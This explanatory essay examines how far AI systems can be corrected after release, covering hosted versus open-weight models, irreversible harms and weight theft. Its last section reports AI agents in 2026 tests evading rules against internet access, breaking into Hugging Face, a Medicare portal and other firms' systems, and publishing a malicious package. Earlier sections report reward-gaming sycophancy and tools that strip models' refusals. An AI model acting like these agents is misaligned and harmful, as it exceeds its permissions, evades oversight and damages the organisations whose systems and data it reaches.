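# Irreversible harms and unpatchable releases: how much care AI needs before deployment

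## Correction after release and the two ways it fails

Correction after release means releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) system and then repairing its faults as they are found. AI developers took this practice from makers of ordinary software, who have long tested a product, released it, watched what happened and changed it. Regulators rely on it too. The European Union's AI Act, whose definitions are reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses the term "post-market monitoring system" for everything a provider does to learn from a system in use, so that the provider can spot any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

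Correcting an AI system after release can't undo some harms, such as a death or the disclosure of a secret. It is also impossible when the developer can no longer reach the copies that people run. Both limits affect how much pre-release care a system needs. Pre-release care means everything a developer does to lower risk before release, namely testing, safeguards, security, delay and limits on access.

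### Why developers expect to correct things later

Developers need to correct AI systems after release largely because nobody can write down in advance everything a system should and should not do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses contract law and economics to explain why. The paper starts from reinforcement learning, a training method in which the designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each thing the system might do in each situation. Training then pushes the system toward high scores, which causes trouble when the scores don't match what the designer wants. In one OpenAI experiment that the paper cites, the designers rewarded a system for earning points in a boat-racing video game. The trained system circled around some targets that earned points and never finished the race.

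An employer who hires a worker faces much the same gap. The ideal contract, which economists call a complete contingent contract, would fix the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Such contracts hardly ever exist, because drafters fail to foresee some cases, foreseeing them takes time and money the drafters would rather save, and courts could not verify some matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match each reason with a cause of faulty reward functions: designers overlook side effects, they economise on engineering, and they know no training technique for some goals. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

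Sometimes it is sensible to leave gaps in a contract. Two firms that expect to know more next year may sign a thin contract now and renegotiate it later. The paper's AI counterpart is planned iteration on rewards, in which the designer postpones some decisions until more information comes in. The alternative is to hold the system back while the designer gathers that information. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the choice depends on the size and nature of the risks of releasing early. Planned iteration is also reasonable only if the developer can still change the system after release, just as a thin contract is reasonable only if the parties can meet again to amend it.

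AI probably has to rely more on later correction than people rely on renegotiation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and then, once in use, finds a vase in its path. The robot is rewarded for moving boxes and not penalized for breaking things, so it ignores the vase. A human mover with the same bare agreement walks around it, because law and custom fill the gap and she knows she would lose money or reputation if she broke it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build machines that can draw on such outside norms. Until someone does, a person has to notice the broken vase and change the reward, which protects later vases but not the first.

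### Patch, rollback and recall

One well-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling it out on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

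OpenAI had tested the update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the fault, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the main signal that had kept flattery in check. As in the boat race, training rewarded an imperfect measure of what the developers wanted, in this case users' approval instead of points.

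Late on Sunday night the staff rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places in front of every conversation, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. The repair was complete roughly five days after the rollout began.

A patch is a change that repairs a fault in a system already in use, as the new system prompt did in part. A rollback replaces a faulty version with an earlier one. A recall takes the product back or out of service altogether. The AI Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to get a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled after deployers (the organisations and people who use it in their work) have received it. It defines a withdrawal as a measure that aims to keep a system still in the supply chain off the market. The EU amended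 the Act in 2026, and the updated *Article 3* keeps both definitions. Both depend on a measure's aim, so on a plain reading, a provider that asks every customer to delete a file has carried out a recall even if nobody deletes it.

The episode is good evidence for correcting faults after release. OpenAI concedes that it cannot predict every issue, and argues that real-world use helps it see subtle faults, such as a change of tone, that tests miss. It found this one after two days of watching real conversations. More testing of the same kind would probably have changed nothing, since none of it measured the right thing. But the rollback could not help a user who had already quit a job or broken with a relative on the model's encouragement. OpenAI describes no such person, but it does say that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this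 had not been a primary focus of its work.

### Who holds the weights

OpenAI could repair GPT-4o in days because every copy the public used ran on computers the company controlled. People use such a hosted model through an online service, and its provider can change it or switch it off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capabilities, lists what a host can still do after release: monitor use, limit how fast users send requests, detect unusual activity, revoke a user's access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model.

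Correction after release depends on who has the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples, and cites Anthropic's Claude 4 as a model that outsiders can reach only by sending requests to the company. People often loosely call open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code.

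Once someone has downloaded the weights, the host's tools no longer work on that copy. They can train it further for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper machines, connect it to other software and pass the result on. *MAIAM* notes that none of this requires the developer's cooperation "or even its knowledge".

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a patch, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it cannot guarantee that users will adopt it, whereas the host of a centrally served model can roll out a fix to everyone. A rollback has little effect when there is no central service to roll back. A recall is the least effective of the three. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which is a real obstacle to casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. *Open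 Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also concludes that no reliable method exists to stop people from using and sharing copies that have already been released.

A release is patchable if the developer can still change or withdraw every working copy, and unpatchable if there are working copies the developer can neither change nor withdraw. "Withdraw" here means taking a copy out of use, which is broader than the Act's definition. A developer can deliberately make a release unpatchable by publishing the weights, and a theft or leak can do the same to a hosted model without the developer's choosing it. Although nobody can fix every copy of an unpatchable release, a company that runs its own copy may well be able to fix a fault in it sooner than a distant provider would, which is one of the things people like about open weights.

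### Four situations

Correction after release can fail because the developer can't reach the system or because no one can repair the harm, and either can happen without the other. The grid shows the possible combinations, with an invented everyday example of each.

| | Patchable release | Unpatchable release |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that someone can repair | A shop's hosted chatbot promises customers a discount that does not exist. The shop honours it, and the provider corrects the chatbot the same week. | Small firms run a downloaded bookkeeping model that puts a common expense in the wrong tax category. Each firm can file a corrected return, but the error keeps turning up in copies that nobody updates. |
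| Irreversible harm | A clinic's hosted assistant sends a patient's diagnosis to her neighbour. The provider closes the gap within hours. The neighbour still knows. | A man uses a downloaded image model to make a fake nude picture of a former colleague. People copy the picture, and he keeps the model. |

Correction after release works well for errors like the discount. The shop loses money for a while, then the matter is over. A developer who spent an extra six months looking for such errors would very likely waste most of that time.

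When a harm is irreversible, fixing the system prevents further harms but does not undo those already done. The damage therefore depends on how many harms occur during the correction lag, the time from the first harm to the moment a fix reaches all copies in use. Suppose a fault in a service with 500 million weekly users irreversibly harms one user in ten million each week. That is 50 people a week, or about 36 over a five-day lag. The provider could reduce that number to 18 by halving the lag, or by halving the rate of harm through more testing before release. Quick correction can therefore replace some pre-release care, but not all of it, because the lag is never zero and the first victim is harmed before anyone knows there is a fault.

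The bookkeeping error is harmless by comparison for any one firm, but it continues until the firms happen to move to something else. If it affects a thousand firms a week and each spends 40 euros fixing it, the total passes two million euros in a year. Harm that is repairable in principle can also easily go unrepaired, because somebody has to notice the error and somebody has to pay. The developer may not know who runs its model, and Bengio and colleagues report that it is unclear who should be held accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes.

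In the last cell, neither kind of correction is possible. The developer cannot take the model away from the man, and nobody can make his colleague's acquaintances forget what they saw. The developer could only have acted against this harm before publishing the weights.

Other people can still act against the harm after release. Websites can take pictures down, and courts can punish the people who make them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that if a developer learns after release that an open-weight model has crossed a line of unacceptable risk, the response must shift to the wider ecosystem, because the release cannot be reversed. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models itself, so it is hardly an argument against openness. These defences change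 little for the developer, because other people control them and it cannot count on their being ready.

A model's column in the grid doesn't show how severe or likely its harms are. A small downloaded program that corrects punctuation is as unpatchable as anything on the right of the grid, but few people need to worry about it. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in joint guidance, covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". Risk also depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. Developers and regulators therefore have to decide how pre-release care should differ from cell to cell, including how long to test and for what, whom to give access first, and when a release's benefits justify harm that nobody will be able to undo.

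Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a company can publish the weights of a hosted model at any time but cannot close an open one. Hosting first therefore has option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until the developer knows more. But researchers and small firms that would have built on the weights cannot recover the months lost to waiting. Z.AI tried to get some of the benefits of both approaches with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. It first let vetted security partners examine the model, then opened a hosted service to more users, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

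## Judging whether a release can be changed or withdrawn

Hosting a model before publishing it preserves the option to change course only if the developer can correct the hosted version. Correction requires that someone notices the fault, someone finds its cause, someone makes a fix, the fix reaches every copy in use, and people stop using the old version. If any of these steps fails, some people will keep using a faulty version.

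OpenAI completed all five with GPT-4o in about five days. Evaluators outside the company identified the flattery after the release, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. OpenAI still had the previous model and could restore it without first working out exactly what had gone wrong. Because the model was hosted, delivering the fix also ended use of the faulty version. In other forms of release, these are separate tasks, and often someone other than the developer has to do them.

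### Five forms of release

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes access to models as a spectrum with one sharp division, at the point where the public can download the weights. A developer keeps a host's means of correcting the model only until that point. The division is useful, but many kinds of access fall before it, and some may not allow correction. For example, a company that installs its model in a customer's data centre may be unable to see or change that copy, even though it hasn't published the weights.

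| Form of release | Notice the fault | Find the cause | Make a fix | Get it to every copy | Stop use of the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Provider watches use but misses some faults | Provider | Provider | Provider, at once | Provider, at some cost to customers |
| Hosted service that customers can fine-tune | Harder, since each version behaves differently | Provider | **Strained:** each version may need its own fix | Provider | Provider, but customers lose their own work |
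| Copies on customers' machines | Customers have to report it | Developer, if customers share records | Developer | **Weak:** customers have to install it | **Weak:** customers have to delete it |
| Gated download (approved applicants only) | Downloaders have to report it | Developer or downloaders | Developer or downloaders | **Weak:** developer can only write to the people it approved | **Breaks** |
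| Open weights | Anyone, if they report it | Anyone | Anyone | **Breaks** | **Breaks** |

The provider of a hosted service has a range of responses short of switching the model off. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists restrictions on particular users, frequency of use, features and permitted uses, with full shutdown as the last resort. It describes a hypothetical company that raises its hourly limit on requests, which makes automated agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that an opposition group is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers such as emergency services, and spends several months dealing with the culprits before lifting the limit again.

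Journalists, rather than the company, make the discovery in this story, which is realistic because noticing a fault is usually the weakest step in correcting a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues expect providers to have more data than they can handle, to struggle to balance false alarms against missed cases, and to face skilled attackers who evade monitoring. Some faults also appear only after release, when outsiders find new ways to build on the model.

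A company that hosts its own model can at least see how people use it. Anthropic found people using its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and banned and reported the accounts. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, this was possible partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas of harm that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Nobody outside the company can tell what share of all such operations it caught.

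Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. Tse and colleagues point out that customers can override the model's safeguards this way, and that even harmless examples can weaken them by accident. The provider can still patch the release because it holds every version, but repairing the original model doesn't fix the versions customers have already trained from it. If 2,000 customers have their own versions, the provider has to retrain 2,000 models or put one filter in front of them all. The filter is much quicker, but it catches only what its makers thought to look for.

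A hospital may want to run the model in its own building so that patients' records never leave. The developer then depends on the hospital to report faults, install updates and delete old files. A contract can require all of this, and the developer knows whom to contact, which is probably good enough for ten hospitals with competent technicians. Researchers are also working on ways to keep weights encrypted so that a copy runs only after an authorised decryption step, which might allow a developer to disable a copy remotely. Tse and colleagues consider these methods promising, but nobody has demonstrated them on the largest models.

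A gated download gives the developer only a list of names. The developer can warn everyone on the list but has no technical way to change or withdraw a file once someone has saved it. The list is also out of date as soon as one approved person passes the file on.

Open weights make it easier to find the cause of a problem, because outsiders can look inside the model, check the developer's claims and work on a fix without asking permission. Getting the fix to everyone who has a copy is harder. People download OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. One person can download the file many times, so this isn't a count of users, but OpenAI has no way to contact them all.

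### After the weights are public

The developer of an open-weight model can still ask hosting sites to remove it, enforce a licence, publish a corrected version or trace the models that others build from it. None of these lets the developer change or delete a copy on someone else's computer, but each can reduce the number of people who use a flawed version.

The best figures on withdrawal come from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals the original developers had trained in. It found 3,471 published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 repackaged versions, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. The totals are approximate because 10a Labs counted repositories, which can contain the same weights, and used a language model to sort them. One producer, huihui-ai,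 had posted 192 altered models, which other people had turned into roughly 1,800 repackaged copies. Those copies would stay up if Hugging Face deleted huihui-ai's account.

The one large removal in 10a Labs' data involved an account called Triangle104, which had posted 936 repackaged models, about one in nine of all those counted. Its profile and models later disappeared from Hugging Face. The other eight-ninths were in other people's accounts, as were most of the altered models that repackagers work from, so most of what Triangle104 had posted very likely survives in some other file. As long as the original weights are online, anyone can also make new altered versions to replace those taken down. In late 2025 a programmer published Heretic, a tool that strips a model's refusals with a single command, and the output of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

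10a Labs emphasises how hard these models are to remove, but its figures suggest that removal can still do some good. Three accounts had posted 52% of the repackaged copies. The company also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use altered models, a quarter of them explicitly malicious. Of the 1,643, 43% mentioned Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with one command, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025 as Ollama matured, months before Heretic appeared. People mostly use what is easy to get, so a few platforms could make stripped models much less convenient for casual users by removing them.

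Licence terms restrain companies that can be found and have a reputation to protect, but they do little against fraudsters. They also tend to get lost as models change hands. Tse and colleagues report that when people modify a model and upload the result, the original restrictions do not reliably carry over.

Users may ignore a corrected version for good reasons, such as having tested the old one and built products on it. Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn that retraining and redistributing weights may lag behind new threats. They advise companies to keep several layers of control around the model that they can update quickly, such as filters, access limits and human oversight. They also advise checking a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file is the one its developer published. Fixes need this check too, since a criminal could offer a tampered model as the repaired one. Help Net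 Security describes how researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight models using a public dataset and a rented processor.

Developers can make a model traceable by hiding a watermark in its weights, and researchers can sometimes infer from a model's weights which older model it came from. Tse and colleagues concede that a user can defeat both methods with some effort. Tracing can help investigators find where a harmful model came from, but by then the model is already in use.

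### Releases nobody chose

Meta's first LLaMA language models are a well-known example of a failed attempt to restrict downloads. When Meta announced the models in February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files kept circulating, and hobbyists were soon running the models on their laptops. That July, Meta released the models' successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

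A customer can also leak a model. In January 2024 a model made by the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

No comparable theft of a leading hosted model's weights seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that none happened, because a thief who wanted to use the weights quietly would not announce it. In the nearest case, in April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back as too dangerous for general release, by guessing where it was located (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). A host can close that sort of gap, because people who only gain access to a model do not get a copy of its weights.

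Rivals can also copy much of what a hosted model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, notes that OpenAI and Google published similar claims about Chinese companies around the same time.

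The numbers have since grown. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign going back to July. It reported related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked the core group to Moonshot.

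The accusers compete with the accused, and nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would settle whether the accusations are true, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot has denied building its models this way. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026), for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that the accusations reflect "technological hegemony anxiety" and that the whole industry uses distillation. American agencies backed the accusers on 8 September with an advisory that named six Chinese firms. But the public disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of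 Model Distillation* (2026). It seems likely that somebody queried these models on a huge scale, but it is much less certain how much capability they took away.

A distilled model imitates the original, often less capably. The developer can still patch the original but can't change the imitation. If Anthropic repairs Claude or shuts it down, a model trained on Claude's answers is unaffected, and Anthropic thinks such a model is unlikely to have kept Claude's safeguards. If the imitation's maker publishes its weights, nobody can withdraw it.

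Hosts can slow the copying. Anthropic says its own early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%, and that it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. Identifying a copier apparently doesn't stop the copying at once, because Anthropic's count of Alibaba's exchanges runs into July, though the press had reported its complaint about Alibaba by 25 June. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes a route that is harder to close, in which foreign developers buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

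### Keeping the weights secure

The developer of a hosted model can patch every copy only while the weights are secure. If someone steals the weights, updates to the hosted service won't change the stolen copy, and the developer may not know the theft happened. Weight security is therefore as much a part of pre-release care as testing. It also has to start earlier than testing, because a thief can take a model that its developer has not yet released or has decided never to release.

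In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn that compression makes model weights easier to steal, and that the incentive to steal them grows as models become more powerful and more expensive to develop. If a model takes up a terabyte and a thief can smuggle out ten gigabytes a day unnoticed, the theft takes 100 days. If he can first compress the file to a tenth of its size, it takes ten, and the defenders have ninety fewer days to catch him.

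In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had tightened security around its weights, including limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them, which makes the weights harder to smuggle out. It did not claim to be safe from state-backed attackers who target the company specifically. RAND, an American research institute, had proposed five levels of security in 2024, ranging from stopping amateurs to withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A promise to protect the weights means little unless the developer says which of these attackers it expects to stop.

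Most large developers publish frontier safety policies, which promise particular safeguards once a model crosses a set capability threshold. There has been little outside assessment of these promises. Zhang writes that the policies' effectiveness remains largely untested and that nobody knows whether companies would keep to them under pressure. The safest assumption for a regulator is that a hosted model will stay patchable if ordinary thieves try to steal it, but may not if a determined government does.

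Retiring a model doesn't end the risk of theft if its developer keeps the weights. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how open-source applications cope when a hosted model disappears, reports that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of models it retires. Old weights are useful for purposes such as research and rollbacks, but someone has to keep guarding them.

### When a host cannot simply switch a model off

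A provider with secure weights can still find it hard to withdraw a model, because people come to rely on it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users who were attached to the older model complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI had needed to correct the same model's flattery in April. It could have refused to bring the model back, and presumably would have if GPT-4o had been plainly dangerous. But most faults are less obvious, and a company will hesitate longer to withdraw a product that its customers love.

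OpenAI promises business customers at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and as little as two weeks for a preview. Anthropic promises them at least 60 days for publicly released models. These periods are for planned retirements, and customers write their software around them. If a provider withdraws a model overnight, the software of every customer who relied on the notice stops working immediately.

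O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to write the right to restrict a model into their contracts and to arrange fallback systems for customers in advance. They also warn that a provider who acts early may lose money and reputation, and may fall behind competitors who do not. These risks give regulators a reason not to accept the claim "we can always switch it off" without question.

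Restrictions can also block legitimate users. When agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face tried to use advanced hosted models in its investigation. According to CBS News, the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models, which no provider can restrict.

Finally, fixing a model does not change the answers it has already given. If a hosted coding assistant has written the same security flaw into a thousand programs, correcting the assistant repairs none of them. The provider can warn the affected customers if it has kept records. That is a reason to keep records, though customers with confidential work may reasonably object.

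### A checklist for sorting a release

A developer can take these questions in order and stop as soon as one of them makes the release unpatchable.

1. **Can people outside the company download the weights and keep them?** If so, the release is unpatchable, even if the developer approves each person.
2. **Do customers run copies on their own machines?** If the developer cannot update or disable those copies without the customers' help, it should treat the release as unpatchable. An exception is reasonable when the customers are few, their contracts oblige them to act, and the developer has rehearsed a recall with them.
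3. **Who would want to steal the weights, and could the developer's security stop them?** If the likely thief is stronger than the defences, the release needs the care due to an unpatchable one.
4. **Can the developer repair or block every fine-tuned version at once?** If not, the release is patchable but slow to correct, and testing should cover what customers can do by fine-tuning.
5. **Is there an older model or another fallback ready, and do contracts allow an immediate switch?** A developer that has never tried the switch should not assume that it takes a day.
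6. **Who would notice a fault?** If the answer is mostly outsiders, they need an easy way to report it and someone who reads the reports.
7. **Where will the model's answers have gone by then?** Code, documents and medical advice stay in use after the model has changed, so a patchable model can still do damage that its provider cannot patch.

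## Judging which harms a later fix cannot undo

A provider that can repair every copy of a model within a day still needs to know which harms will outlast the repair. The word "irreversible" isn't enough to identify these harms. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. If Jones plays tennis instead of working, he never gets those hours back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also irreversible, but it doesn't call for special precautions.

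Sunstein thinks that some people who worry about irreversible harm care about option value, and would pay something to avoid a step they can't take back while they are still learning how bad the loss might be. Others mean that certain things have no substitute. A species, a friendship or a child isn't worth a sum of money in the way that a second-hand car is. Such things still aren't infinitely valuable, since parents take some precautions for their children and skip others.

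### Three tests

Sunstein writes about forests, species and the climate, but his distinctions apply fairly well to AI. A developer can begin by asking whether anyone could restore things to how they were, and at what cost. Sunstein treats this as a matter of degree. People can restore a lost forest, sometimes at great expense, but they can't bring back 200 people who have died from air pollution. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds a case in which a remedy exists but outsiders may never know whether it was enough. This is often true of stolen data, because the thief may promise to delete the file, and may do it, but the victim can't check.

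The developer should then ask whether money could fully compensate the victim. American judges face this question when someone requests a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the other side from acting until the court decides the case. The person requesting it has to show that irreparable harm is likely without the order. If a payment after the trial would be enough, the judge will usually let the other side go ahead. In *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987), the Supreme Court refused to presume that environmental damage is always irreparable, but it accepted that such an injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages". Sunstein reads this unexplained remark as an implicit recognition that some things have no substitute.

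To win an injunction, a plaintiff must show harm that is serious as well as irreparable. The judge weighs that harm against the harm the injunction would cause.

Finally, the developer should ask whether the harm spreads by itself. Sunstein has no such test, but he discusses the judge Richard Posner's related point that greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere, so their concentration can keep rising even while yearly emissions fall. A harm that spreads by itself is worse, because it grows even after its source has stopped completely. For example, after a provider fixes an image model, people can go on copying the pictures it already made.

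Restoration and money decide whether a harm is irreversible. Spread affects how much damage is still to come after the fix.

### Five kinds of harm

| Harm | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Can money make the victim whole? | Does it spread by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | No | No | Only if the cause does, as with an infection |
| Disclosure of private data | Sometimes: a bank can replace a card number, but nobody can replace a medical history | Sometimes | Yes, once someone posts or sells the data |
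| Intimate images | No, though websites can remove the copies they find | Rarely | Yes |
| Spread of dangerous knowledge | Only by removing the weakness that the knowledge exploits | Not if someone uses it to kill | Yes |
| Ordinary financial loss | Yes | Yes, if somebody pays | Rarely |

Death is the clearest example of a harm that a later fix cannot undo. A court can award the family money, which may replace a lost income but does nothing for the person who died. But governments accept some risk of death whenever they allow cars or surgery, so a harm's permanence can't justify unlimited precaution.

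Each item of private data needs to be judged separately, because only some leaks can be fixed later. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, provided it learns of the theft before the thief uses the password. A leaked diagnosis has no such fix, because a patient's medical history cannot be replaced. A developer whose model handles both should therefore look much harder, before release, for ways the model might reveal a diagnosis than for ways it might reveal a password.

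Intimate images, such as the fake picture of a former colleague, fail all three tests. A fake can do much the same damage as a real photograph, since viewers may not know it is fake or may not care.

Dangerous knowledge is an unusual case because releasing it only makes harm possible. If a model reveals a flaw in a widely used program, the information stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the fix, but instructions for growing a dangerous virus stay useful for much longer. A company that hosts a model can't take back instructions the model has already given to a hundred people, but it can refuse to help them further, and someone with a recipe but little laboratory experience may need a lot more help. The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off that further help.

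Ordinary financial losses are easy to judge, and they make up most of what goes wrong with business software. They are repaired if the victim gets the money back, even from someone other than the culprit. If a hosted assistant pays a false invoice and the swindler disappears, an insurer can still reimburse the customer. Developers can therefore make more losses repairable by arranging compensation before release. The exceptions are losses so large that a family loses its home or a firm closes before the payment arrives.

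### Counting the harms before correction

The correction lag allows a developer to estimate how many harms will occur before a fix works:

harms before correction = rate of harm × correction lag

Suppose a fault in a hosted model causes 10 harms a day, and the provider takes 20 days to find it and 2 more to fix it. The fault causes 220 harms in total. If the provider could fix the fault as soon as it was found, it would prevent 20 of those harms, but if it found the fault in half the time, it would prevent 100.

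If the same fault is in published weights that people use for five years without a fix, the lag is the whole period of use, and the total is 10 × 365 × 5 = 18,250 harms, or 83 times as many. A developer can use this ratio when deciding how long to test, but only after checking the assumptions behind it.

The calculation assumes the rate of harm stays the same for five years. People tend to move to newer models, and if use of the old one halves every year, the total drops to about 5,100, which is 23 times the hosted figure. The calculation also assumes both versions cause harm at the same rate. But a popular hosted service may have a hundred times as many users as the open version. At 1,000 harms a day, it would cause 22,000 harms before the fix, more than the open weights would cause in five years.

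The formula also treats all harms alike. If the harms are wrong invoices, the 220 customers can get their money back, but if they are intimate images, the count is too low for both versions because each picture keeps reaching new people after the model has changed.

The ratio is most misleading when the first event is the whole catastrophe. Suppose a model gives one person the help he needs to start an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. The developer patches the model 22 days later if it is hosted, but can't if it is open-weight. The epidemic kills 10,000 people either way, so the ratio is 1 and the patch saves nobody, unless someone else was about to try the same thing. For a fault of this kind, a patchable release needs as much care as an unpatchable one. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, likewise proposes one principle for irreversible risks and a separate one for catastrophic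 risks, with special precautions against the worst case.

A host still has one possible advantage, since it may see warnings, such as failed attempts, and shut the model down before the first event. How useful this is depends on whether anyone acts on the warnings.

### Harms that outlasted the fix in 2026

OpenAI had such warnings before its agents, whose hacking skills it was testing, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in late May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know what the message board meant, and the tests resumed. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

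The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors with this incident in mind.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its staff revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). That repaired part of the damage, but the agents had also opened some internal datasets, and some agents had copied private test data into a public dataset. The model behind most of the attack was for internal use only, and OpenAI has quarantined its weights. This stops the model from repeating the attack,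 but it can't undo any disclosure of the data.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

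In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, faster than most developers could have. By then 15 real systems had run it, and the model had used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.

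The slowest notification concerned Australia. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the public models' usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and opened non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs, but OpenAI didn't email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for public tips, where staff saw it the following afternoon. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September.

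| Intrusion | First access | Developer knew | Owner knew | Time until the owner knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 5 days at most |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from OpenAI | 12 weeks |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | April for the earliest | 24 July | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic could reach | Up to about 4 months |

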